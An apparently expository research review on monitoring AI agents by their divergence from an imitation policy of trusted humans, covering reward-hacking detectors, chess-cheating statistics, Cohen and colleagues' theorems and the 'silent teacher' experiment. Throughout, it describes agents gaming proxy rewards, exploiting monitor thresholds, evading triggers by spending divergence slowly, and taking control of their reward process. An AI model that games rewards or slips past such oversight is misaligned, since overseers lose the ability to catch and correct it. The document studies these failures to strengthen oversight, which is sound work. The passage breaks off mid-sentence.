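For language models, distances between probabilities depend heavily on wording. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between responses instead. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of numbers, and its training favors keeping information that predicts human preferences and discarding the rest. The reference responses come from the model before reinforcement learning, when it had learned to imitate example conversations.

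The reference model's responses form a cloud in this compressed space, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A new response with representation s gets a score equal to its Mahalanobis distance from the cloud:

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the center of the cloud in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations. If two coordinates are uncorrelated and a response is 3 standard deviations out on one and 4 on the other, its distance is 5. When the cloud follows a bell curve in every direction, statistical tables give the chance of a distance at least this large, and the method can flag any response where that chance is below 1%. Developers can then track the share of responses flagged during training, which would stay at about 1% if the model had not changed.

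Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label hacked responses by looking for common patterns, such as excessive caution. In four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these responses lay far outside the cloud, while the trained models' ordinary responses stayed inside it. A simple log ratio cannot make this distinction. But the outliers appeared in InfoRM's compressed space and not in a standard reward model's space. Because GPT-4 was looking for familiar patterns, the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

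In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the log ratio to reconstruct the reward that had changed a model's behavior. This is possible because the log ratio tracks the reward at the KL-regularized optimum. They showed a network five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the model before reinforcement learning, and taught it to pick out the trained model's. The network's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with those of the actual reward models.

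Beigi and colleagues broke the score down into many features to separate hacked responses from good ones that also earn high rewards. They used labeled examples of hacking to find the features that were unusually strong in those examples, which included needless caveats, repetition and stock phrases of refusal. The combined strength of these features detected three kinds of hacking with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the proxy reward alone and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as flagging long answers.

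The comparison did not include the plain log ratio. Since that ratio tracks the proxy reward, a reasonable guess is that distance alone would have scored about 0.7. The improvement came from knowing what the hacks looked like. Beigi and colleagues estimate that the method needs 100 to 500 labeled examples and acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated kinds of hacking.

Other recent detectors don't use a reference policy. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) calculated how a model's parameters would have to change to make each of its responses more likely. It compressed these changes, called gradients, into short "fingerprints" and sorted them into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, then examined 16 examples from each cluster to decide which cluster contained the hacking.

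In their mathematics and programming tests, the prompt contained the correct answer in disguised form. To find out whether a model had relied on it, the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model's answer became wrong. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacked with the share of hacked responses that are flagged. On programming problems, fingerprints scored about 80%, a model that read the written reasoning for signs of cheating scored about 10%, and TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can answer, scored about 60%. On logic questions, the scores were about 80%, 40% and 60%, in the same order. Fingerprints became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacked, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

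*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addressed a different problem, finding when hacking begins during training. Its detector, RHDA, uses a training run's prompts, outputs and scores. In six controlled runs, RHDA located the start of hacking more accurately than Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, which often recognized the hacking but placed its start too early or too late. Neither this test nor the one with fingerprints included distance from a reference policy as a comparison, so they do not show which approach is better.

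One of the six detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) is much closer to a comparison with an imitation policy. It learns how often each action follows the previous two in normal runs, then flags runs whose actions are, on average, unusually improbable given those frequencies. Together, the six detectors had a precision of 78.4%, so about one flag in five was wrong, and they caught 81.7% of the hacking that experts had identified. These figures are weak evidence of how well distance alone detects hacking, because two of the other detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which operators normally cannot observe.

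### Unfamiliar situations

Detectors that react to unfamiliar situations can raise false alarms. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, tested this with a simulated drone that avoids obstacles. They rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the drone's average performance. Two standard detectors, which treat weak outputs from the drone's policy as a sign of unfamiliar surroundings, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets.

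The researchers' own detectors flagged 0.1%. These ignore how unusual the surroundings are and measure how badly the robot performs. Training provides an upper limit on the average cost in familiar conditions, where cost runs from 0 to 1. If the average cost over n new trials exceeds that limit by t, the chance of so bad a result in familiar conditions is at most

exp(−2nt²)

For a robot arm trained to pick up mugs, the limit was a failure rate of 0.1. If the arm dropped three of its first four bowls, its observed failure rate would exceed the limit by 0.65 (t). If its true failure rate were within the limit, the chance of an excess at least that large would be at most 3.4%. In the experiments, the detectors flagged bowls as a problem after three attempts with a real arm and four in simulation.

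The robot has to fail a few times before this accuracy is possible, which is acceptable when it drops bowls but not when an agent deletes accounts. A divergence trigger works before the action, and it does not fire in new surroundings if both policies respond to them in the same way.

Distance from a trusted policy shares another weakness with the standard detectors: it misses dangers that do not change the policy's input. When Farid and colleagues turned a fan on a real drone, the policy's input did not change, because the drone received only images of the distances to obstacles. A detector that relied on the policy's output could not have detected the wind. Similarly, if a support ticket omits the fact that makes a refund dangerous, the agent and the imitation policy may both approve the refund, and their probabilities will not reveal the danger.

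### An agent that disagrees with a fraud classifier

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) comes closest to testing disagreement as a reason for human review. A conventional classifier first estimated how likely each simulated mobile payment was to be fraudulent. A language-model agent then investigated 60 uncertain cases, half of them fraudulent, with access to the classifier's estimate and other evidence. The agent was right in 39 cases, while the classifier alone would have been right in 43.

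Under Sharma's rule, a person reviews a case if the agent contradicts the classifier and the classifier's estimated probability of fraud is at most 35% or at least 65%. The rule escalated two of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong in both. In one, the classifier's estimate was 67.7%, but the agent cleared the payment because it resembled a legitimate payment in the records more closely than a fraudulent one.

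The other 58 cases went through automatically, including 19 errors. Escalating every disagreement would have helped only a little. The agent disagreed with the classifier in eight cases and was wrong in six of them. The classifier also made the other 15 of the agent's 21 errors, so no rule based on disagreement could have caught those.

Sharma's rule corresponds to a threshold of about 1.05 nats if we treat the agent's verdict as certain. A threshold of 3 nats would have flagged no cases. The sample contained only cases with estimates between 20% and 80%, so the classifier gave every possible verdict a probability of at least 20%, and the log ratio could not exceed about 1.6 nats. The same problem arises with uncertain cases in general, because the reference policy gives both the right and the wrong answer a substantial probability.

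The two correct escalations are weak evidence for the rule, because Sharma devised it after seeing the same 60 cases. The classifier was also trained on fraud labels, not human investigators' decisions, so it was not an imitation policy. No one reviewed the escalated cases.

No published trial appears to have tested the full rule, in which distance from a model of human behavior determines which of an agent's decisions people review. The studies above show that distance can sometimes identify bad policies or outputs, but they do not show whether reviewers would correct the decisions flagged for them.

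### Chess cheating detection

Chess officials have for years used a related method to detect players who cheat by taking their moves from a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) looks for players whose moves agree with an engine's more often than their rating would predict. Regan (2025) describes the method in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*. He developed it himself, and it is the only one that FIDE has approved.

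Regan's test for chess cheating has two stages. The screening test compares a player with broad averages for the same rating and converts the result to a scale on which 50 is expected and the standard deviation is 5. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a set of Regan's slides, gives alert levels of 65, 70 and 75, but a screening score is not a formal judgment. The full test takes hours of computation per game. It estimates how likely a player of that rating is to choose each possible move in each position, much as an imitation policy does. It then combines three measures of the player's moves into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the player's result exceeds that expected of an honest player.

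FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set these thresholds:

| Evidence | z-score | Chance for an honest player |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics alone, over the board | 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Statistics alone, online | 4.25 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Statistics in support of other evidence | 2.50 | about 1 in 160 |

The online threshold is lower because cheating is much more common online. A score above either of the first two thresholds creates a presumption of cheating, which the player must rebut if FIDE brings proceedings. People still make the decisions. In an ordinary investigation, a panel of up to three members considers the statistics along with physical evidence, observations and sometimes a grandmaster's opinion. The commission then votes on whether to send the case for judgment.

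These are the chances of a false alarm for one honest player, so with many players some false alarms are likely. Regan estimates that FIDE's prize events produce close to 100,000 individual results a year. Among that many results, chance alone would produce more than a hundred screening scores of 65 or higher and about three of 70 or higher. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s had a screening score of 75 but earned only four points out of nine in the event.

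Most players who go on to the full test had faced positions where the best move was unusually clear. The Spectrum, the University at Buffalo's student newspaper, reported Regan's analysis of a game by the grandmaster Hans Niemann. Niemann matched the engine 71% of the time, about ten points more than usual for a player in Magnus Carlsen's class, but the model projected 69% for the positions he faced. A divergence trigger therefore needs a β that depends closely on the situation. A support desk that compared each decision with the staff's overall habits would flag ordinary responses to unusual tickets.

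Neither Regan's article nor FIDE's regulations report how many cheaters the test misses, but a rough calculation shows how a player who used an engine only lightly could escape detection. Over 100 moves, a player rated 2100 should match the engine about 50 times, with a standard deviation of about 5. Copying the engine on ten of those moves would add only about five matches, or one standard deviation, because about five of the ten would have matched anyway. Reaching a z-score of 5 would take about 25 extra matches.

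Detecting misconduct by distance is also easier in chess than it would be with an AI agent. Using an engine is against the rules however good the moves are, so officials only need to know whether a person chose them. Reviewers at a support desk already know that their agent is not a person, and they need to know whether an unusual action is good for the customer.

### Using one distance for both training and monitoring

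Penalizing an agent's distance from a trusted policy during training may improve its behavior, but it makes the same measure less useful for monitoring afterward, because training then favors exploits that keep the distance small.

Suppose the support desk's agent can stop customers from writing back in two ways, by closing the ticket unsolved or by sending a vague reply that sounds like a solution. Both earn a proxy reward of 5, and neither helps the customer. The staff close 1% of tickets unsolved and send a vague reply to 10%. Since the two actions earn the same reward, suppose an agent trained without a penalty uses each half the time. A second agent follows the optimal policy under a KL penalty of λ = 1.

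| Action | β | Proxy reward | π without penalty | Log ratio | π with penalty | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the case | 0.89 | 1 | 0 | none | 0.129 | −1.93 |
| Send a vague reply | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.792 | 2.07 |
| Close unsolved | 0.01 | 5 | 0.50 | 3.91 | 0.079 | 2.07 |

The penalty reduces the share of customers who get no help from 100% to 87%. But a trigger set at 3 nats stops half of the actions of the agent without the penalty and none of the actions of the agent with it. If reviewers correct everything they see, the penalty therefore makes the overall result considerably worse, raising the share of customers who get no help from 50% to 87%. A threshold of 2 nats would catch both agents' exploits, but only an operator who already suspected the problem would know to lower it.

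Pan and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. They suggested adding an anomaly detector to the training objective, but warned that the agent would then optimize against the detector, so it would have to withstand deliberate attack. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue more generally that training a model and its evaluator together can stabilize the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them.

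Much of the recent work uses the same signal for both detection and training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* trains one model to find exploits in a reward model and another, the Auditor, to detect them. The Auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses while the final model trains. Wang, Pham and colleagues use their fingerprints to select training examples, and Miao and colleagues add the Mahalanobis distance to the training objective as a penalty.

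These uses can be worthwhile. In one test, GPT-4 compared responses from a Llama 2 model trained with Miao and colleagues' penalty and the same model trained without it. On prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 rated the response from the model trained with the penalty better in 39% of comparisons and the other response better in 16%, with the rest tied. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the margin was only 28% to 24%. These ratings are useful evidence because they were not part of the penalty. A drop in Mahalanobis outliers would have been much weaker evidence, since the training directly penalized them.

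An operator who wants both a penalty and a monitor therefore needs evidence that training did not use. A second imitation policy is of limited help if it learned from the same tickets, because it will assign similar probabilities, and an agent that stays close to one policy will usually stay close to the other. People could also check a random sample of the decisions that the trigger let through. This is slower, but it would expose the vague replies.

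## What goes wrong when the human policy is only a learned prediction?

An operator trusts the support staff, but a divergence trigger compares the agent with a model that predicts what they would do. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 that an agent can stay close to such a model while doing things the staff never would. Even small errors in the model can allow this, because training for reward can lead the agent to the situations where they occur.

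### Small gaps do not add up

Training an imitation policy β makes KL(τ‖β) small, where τ is the staff's actual behavior. This divergence is an average over the actions the staff take, so training penalizes β heavily for assigning low probability to something they do, but hardly at all for assigning a small probability to something they never do. A KL penalty on the agent's policy π keeps KL(π‖β) small. Safety depends on KL(π‖τ), the agent's divergence from the staff's actual behavior, which nobody measures directly.

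If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are at most two miles apart. KL divergence does not work like this, as Cohen and colleagues prove with a choice between two outcomes. Suppose people never take a certain action, while the imitation policy and the agent both take it with probability ε/2, where ε is at most 1. Then

- KL(π‖β) = 0
- KL(τ‖β) = −log(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε
- KL(π‖τ) = ∞, because the agent sometimes does something that people never do

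Suppose the support desk's staff never give out a customer's home address, but β predicts that they do so on 1 in 1,000 tickets. This error adds only 0.001 nats per ticket to β's training loss, so its developers would hardly notice it. An agent that gives out the address on 2% of tickets does so at 20 times the rate β predicts, a log ratio just under 3 nats. A trigger set at 3 nats therefore sends none of these disclosures to review. The bound on unreviewed harm still holds, but it is a multiple of β's expected harm, which includes disclosures that the staff would never make.

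### Why a careful predictor leaves room for strange behavior

More data would correct many errors of this kind, but the main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper concerns errors that remain even when an ideal learner has a very long record of human behavior.

The ideal learner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction that considers every program a computer could run. It starts by giving a program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, it shifts weight toward the programs that predicted them well. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. To serve as an imitation policy, it learns from a record of what trusted people saw and did.

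Now suppose that something happens for the first time, such as the first ticket about a new product. Call this event E. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the staff. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts actions that earn close to the highest possible proxy reward.
2. The variant needs extra code to recognize E, calculate the reward and search for a high-scoring policy. If this code takes Δ bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original program's weight.
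3. Because E has never happened before, the two programs have made identical predictions about every past ticket. The data cannot favor either one, so the ratio of their weights has not changed.
4. Every program has such a variant. When E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The imitation policy therefore gives any series of actions after E at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

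The KL divergence of the reward-seeking policy from β is then at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 20, the divergence would be at most 13.9 nats. This bound covers everything the agent does after E, however many actions it takes, and does not depend on how cautious the staff have been.

The learner is reasoning correctly. It has no evidence about what the staff do after E, so it assigns a small probability to every simple rule they might follow, including harmful ones. This does little damage if the imitation policy simply acts, because it would follow the harmful rule only about once in 2^Δ attempts. The danger arises when an optimizer selects that rule because it yields high reward. This difference helps explain why Cohen warns against using an imitator to restrain an optimizer but defends imitation itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter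 (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data affects the bound only through the length of the code needed to recognize E. Once an event has happened, it is no longer unprecedented, so an agent with a longer record has to use a more complicated event. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life.

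They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the time elapsed or even the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof relies on counting time steps. The millionth ticket arrives only once, and "the millionth ticket" is a shorter description than "ticket number 837,461". However long the record is, some later ticket will have a number that is very simple to describe.

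An agent can also save its entire allowance of divergence for after E by copying β until E happens.

The result covers all future time, so the simple event it guarantees might not happen until long after the support desk has closed. To matter for a real agent, such an event would have to happen soon. New products, outages and changes in the law provide many such events, and Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

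### Limits of the theorem

Solomonoff induction requires unlimited computation, so no real system can carry it out. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that the results still matter because Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about learners that are becoming more careful and open-minded. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite research from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that large neural networks have a similar bias toward simple explanations. This research makes the analogy more plausible but does not show that a network assigns any particular harmful rule a probability near 2^−Δ.

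The bound might also be too loose to matter. Cohen and colleagues expect Δ to be modest when E is simple, since a program that adds up rewards is very short, but they do not calculate it for any real system. One term in Δ depends on the exact probability the imitation policy gave to the whole history, and they concede that this term is harder to understand. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, and a penalty or trigger could still be effective far below that.

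The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy exists that diverges little from the learned human policy, but training might not find it. The policy is dangerous only if a near-perfect score indicates harmful behavior. The paper's example is an agent that permanently secures the highest reward by taking control of the process that sets its reward.

Switching from KL divergence to total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved between actions, would make the problem worse. With a limit of 5%, an agent could move 5% of its probability to the highest-scoring action even if people never take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the expected score, even when β copies people perfectly. KL divergence at least rules out any action to which β gives a probability of zero, but a learned β can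 rarely give an action zero probability. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitation policy that asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral, which was trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Each time the student finished a reply, a smaller model called DistilBERT rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral also served as the imitation policy.

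The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty on divergence. Once the agent found a strategy that earned enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a policy with a fixed divergence budget for each conversation. Each token used up an amount equal to its log ratio, and the agent controlled how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token. The budget rose gradually from zero to its final value during the first half of training. Three agents had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10. The researchers discarded one of those four because it earned much less reward than the others.

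With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and DistilBERT rated the empty reply as neutral, which gave the agent a reward of 0.5. Silent exchanges use very few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards before the conversation ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used almost all of the budget to make silence more likely and partly succeeded.

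Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty lines from the teacher, Mixtral predicted more of them, so each further empty reply added almost no divergence. The researchers then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same budgets. The share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, although each budget now had to cover twice as many tokens. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total divergence, since behavior can change completely even when the average divergence per token is low.

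A limit of 10 nats is looser than it may sound, because e¹⁰ is about 22,026. If Mixtral on its own would produce a silent teacher in one conversation out of 22,026, an agent could imitate only those conversations and diverge from Mixtral by 10 nats. The limit therefore allows an agent to show, in every conversation, any behavior that Mixtral would produce at least that often. At 20 nats, the threshold is one conversation in about 485 million.

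Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats away from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict. This is a judgment, because nobody counted how often teachers stay silent in Mixtral's training data. If that data included blank forms and damaged transcripts, where one empty line often follows another, Mixtral may even have predicted it correctly and still been a poor model of a teacher.

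GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose each side.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent vs. Mixtral | 15.3% vs. 84.7% | 29.0% vs. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent vs. Mixtral | 11.3% vs. 88.7% | 4.0% vs. 96.0% |
| 20-nat agent vs. 10-nat agent | 17.7% vs. 82.3% | 14.3% vs. 85.7% |

The margins of error were between 2 and 5 percentage points. The agent with the larger budget was worse and simpler, as the theory would suggest. The experiment did not test whether the highest-scoring behavior is usually simple. Silence happened to be simple and to score well under the scoring rule used here. The researchers also say that their models were too weak to show the full failure.

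*Sparse but Critical* provides newer evidence, from mathematics problems. It gave the original model everything the trained model had written so far and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. The gaps were very small at most positions, which shows that the original model would continue the trained model's text in much the same way, but not that it would have written the same text from the start. When the researchers inserted only the first few of the trained model's choices and let the original model finish alone, accuracy already improved measurably. The large gaps were less concentrated at the start than in the silent-teacher experiment, because some also appeared sporadically later in the answers.

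### Only the first odd steps look odd

A divergence trigger has the same weakness if β bases its predictions on the agent's earlier actions as though a person had taken them. Suppose β predicts that staff close 1% of tickets without solving them, but assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a rule that they close every ticket about a newly launched product this way. The old records contain no launch, so they cannot rule this out. On launch day, the agent closes every such ticket unsolved. Each closure is 100 times as likely under the rule as under normal practice, so it multiplies the odds of the rule by 100.

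| Ticket | β's belief in the odd rule beforehand | β's probability of closing | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1.00% | 4.61 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 4.60 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 1.98% | 3.92 |
| 4 | 50% | 50.5% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.01 |

A trigger set at 3 nats stops the first three closures and none of the later ones. The log ratios add up to at most 13.8 nats, the logarithm of a million, however many tickets the agent closes. Over a thousand tickets, they average 0.014 nats per ticket.

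The reviewers' first few decisions are therefore unusually important. If they reject the first closure and solve the ticket themselves, β learns that the odd rule is false, and the next closure scores 4.6 again. If they approve the first three, perhaps because each looks reasonable on a busy day, later closures will not raise an alarm. The same happens if the system only records its alarms and lets the agent continue.

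A running total of the log ratios keeps the early evidence, and a threshold of 6.9 would stop the second closure. But the total would never reach a threshold above 13.8. An agent that keeps behaving strangely is certain to cross every threshold eventually only if β does not adapt to its behavior.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains why β adapts in this way. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize, and an expert who knows which one always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. After picking box 1, say, it treats its own guess as the choice of someone who knew and becomes certain that the prize is there, although the correct probability is still one half.

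The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about the hidden facts that would have guided an expert. The model still learns from what happens after each action. For a divergence trigger, β would predict what a person would do if they took over the conversation now, without assuming that a person had good reasons for the agent's earlier steps. In the launch-day example, the probability β gives the odd rule would stay at one in a million unless customers' replies supported it, and every closure would score 4.6.

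This is difficult to do exactly, because the calculation requires knowing which hidden facts influence which actions. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a model to treat actions as interventions if the error signals are counterfactual. At the support desk, staff could read the agent's conversations and say what they would do next, and β could learn from their answers. A simpler measure is to show β one ticket at a time, so that closing one ticket does not make closing the next look normal. However, the agent's earlier steps in the same conversation can still affect β's predictions, and β cannot learn about real changes in procedure from other tickets.

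A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues suggested checking whether behavior looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. For example, the summary "The teacher never spoke" would look strange even if each empty line was predictable from the one before. The commenter noted that someone would have to test whether summaries of good and bad behavior differ in probability.

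### Handing over control when something new happens

Since β is least informative after an unprecedented event, an agent could hand over control based only on how novel the state is. Ebtekar and Cohen designed such an agent by reversing the theorem's reasoning. Their agent also assigns a small probability to every simple rule, including the rule that disaster follows the first occurrence of E, but it is designed to guard against that possibility.

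Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a reward of −L as possible, where L is a large number. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, takes over. If the agent gives probability p to an endless run of −L, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1,999, a probability of 1 in 1,000 is enough to bring in the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's reward-seeking part will never be the first to cause any event with a short enough description. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required. They also prove that handovers to the mentor become rare over time, and that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor.

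Like the learner in the original theorem, this agent would need unlimited computation. It also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so, like a quantilizer, it may be limited to results that people can achieve. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion made the same objection to the original proposal.

Another commenter doubted that human behavior is a worse guide than reward in new situations, since anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new case can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. The reply was that reward is easier to extrapolate, because a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to predict the steps that produced it. Reviewers could judge such results directly, as with AlphaEvolve's matrix method, but that doesn't help when an irreversible intermediate step causes the harm.

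### Whose behavior does the model predict?

Even in familiar situations, β may be predicting the wrong people. Cohen and colleagues assume that the people behind the training data would avoid the outcomes the designers fear. That assumption is not guaranteed to hold for a pretrained language model. Its training data includes writing by novelists, salespeople and fraudsters as well as competent clerks, and some of the more recent text came from other language models.

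β's prediction is roughly an average over the kinds of author who might have written the text so far. Suppose 94% of the probability goes to competent clerks, who brush off a customer 1% of the time, and 6% goes to careless sellers, who do so 80% of the time. Then β gives brushing off a probability of 5.7%. An agent that brushes off every customer scores only about 2.9 nats, so a trigger set at 3 nats doesn't fire. The trigger can also fire on good behavior. If only one author in a thousand knows the right repair for a rare fault, an agent that reliably uses it scores 6.9 nats, although every specialist at the desk would have done the same.

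Telling the model that it is an experienced support agent should shift its prediction toward competent clerks, but the operator can measure how far only by comparing it with real decisions by the desk's staff. Training on the desk's own records is better, provided people made the decisions in them. Suppose the agent already handles 60% of forgotten-password tickets and closes 35% of those unsolved, while the staff close 1% of theirs unsolved. A new β trained on all the tickets would put the chance of closing a ticket unsolved at about 21%. The agent's log ratio would fall from 3.56 to about 0.5, even though its behavior had not changed. The operator therefore has to keep human decisions separate from the agent's, and there are fewer of these as the agent takes over more of the work.

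Centaur is the best-known attempt to predict human decisions directly. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, describes it as a model for any task that can be put into words. Centaur's developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on Psych-101. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), this dataset holds 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. The same paper describes training much smaller models on these data, the smallest with 135 million parameters.

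*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Centaur matched human behavior more closely than the original Llama model and existing cognitive models, including on tasks outside its training data. This is good evidence that training on human choices produces a better β than a general language model. Critics have mostly questioned what the result shows about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) concerns the limits of prediction as explanation, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating similar behavior as a sign of similar mental processes. A trigger needs only the prediction, but a model that predicts well for the wrong reasons is more likely to fail in a new situation, where a trigger would depend on it most.

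Choices in psychology experiments are also very different from decisions at work. A model with a good average score can still make large errors on the rare choices that matter most for a trigger. For example, if the true chance of an action is 1 in 10,000 and β puts it at 1 in 100, the log ratio is too low by 4.6 nats.

Predicting a particular person's behavior is harder still. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) notes that Psych-101 does not link each participant's data across tasks, so Centaur was not trained to predict someone's behavior in one task from their behavior in another. The paper introduces a dataset with these links and a model trained to make such predictions.

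Progress of this kind could make a trigger worse if β sees the agent's history. A model that is good at recognizing individuals would treat the agent as another individual with unusual habits and learn to expect those habits. An operator wants to know what a competent staff member would do in the agent's position, so β should adapt to the staff's earlier behavior, not the agent's.

The operator can check β against tickets that people handled and that were left out of its training. If the staff took a given action on none of 3,000 such tickets, the operator can be 95% confident that they take it on fewer than one in a thousand comparable tickets. The first ticket about a new product has no comparable tickets to check against.

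## Can an agent ask for help when it does not know what a human would do?

An imitation policy may give a refund a 30% chance because staff grant refunds in 30% of such cases, or because its training data included no such cases and the figure is a guess. A divergence trigger treats both situations the same way. An agent that could tell them apart could ask a person whenever it was guessing. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a position paper on when agents should hold back, explains that an agent has to ask early because later steps build on any unverified assumption, and because a sent message or a committed payment may be impossible to undo, whereas a chatbot can correct a misstatement.

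### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that acts only as far as all plausible models of the human agree. At each decision it does the following:

1. It starts from a list of models of the human, each with a weight that reflects how well the model has predicted the human's past actions.
2. It keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the better-supported ones. The number α is very small, so even poorly supported models stay in.
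3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it.
4. It adds up these lowest probabilities. If the models disagree, the total is less than 1, and the imitator asks the human with the probability left over.

Suppose two models of the support staff remain plausible.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the case | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Offer a partial fix | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
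| Close unsolved | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ask a person | | | 0.3 |

The imitator asks for help with 30% of such tickets. It never closes an unsolved ticket on its own, because model A assigns that action zero probability, but a person it asks may still decide to close one.

The imitator asks for help when the models' predictions differ, but randomness within a model does not make it ask. If the staff use two greetings equally often and every remaining model gives each greeting a probability of 50%, the lowest probabilities for the two greetings add up to 1, so the imitator never asks which to use.

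Only the human's own choices change the weights, so this imitator, unlike β in the launch-day example, could close any number of tickets without raising the probability it assigns to the staff doing the same.

### Why it does not overrate an action

If the imitator keeps the true model of the human, the lowest probability that any of its models assigns to an action cannot be higher than the true probability. In the table, the imitator's figures are no higher than model A's or model B's, so this holds whichever model is right.

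The true model might drop off the list after a run of misleading evidence. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of this ever happening is at most α/w, where w is the true model's starting weight. The true model stays on the list as long as its weight is at least α. If the human follows that model, 1 divided by its weight behaves like a gambler's money in fair bets. It starts at 1/w, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever rises above 1/α is at most α/w. With a starting weight of 1 in 1,000 and α at 1 in 100,000, the true model has at least a 99% chance of staying on the list forever.

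The human also acts when the imitator asks, which slightly raises the total probability of each action a, to at most (1 + θ)τ(a), where θ is the chance of asking and τ is the human's true policy. If model A is right, the imitator and the human together solve 71% of the tickets in the table, while the human alone solves 70%. Expected harm on that decision is at most 1.3 times the human's.

These factors can compound over a long run, and the guarantee for whole runs is much weaker. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the human acting throughout is also unlikely with the imitator, but the upper limit on the imitator's probability shrinks slowly, roughly as the inverse cube of the logarithm of the human's probability. Once an event is rare enough, squaring the human's probability, say from one in a trillion to one in a trillion trillion, makes the limit only about eight times smaller.

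### How often it asks

The imitator asks less as it learns. For a set of k possible actions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

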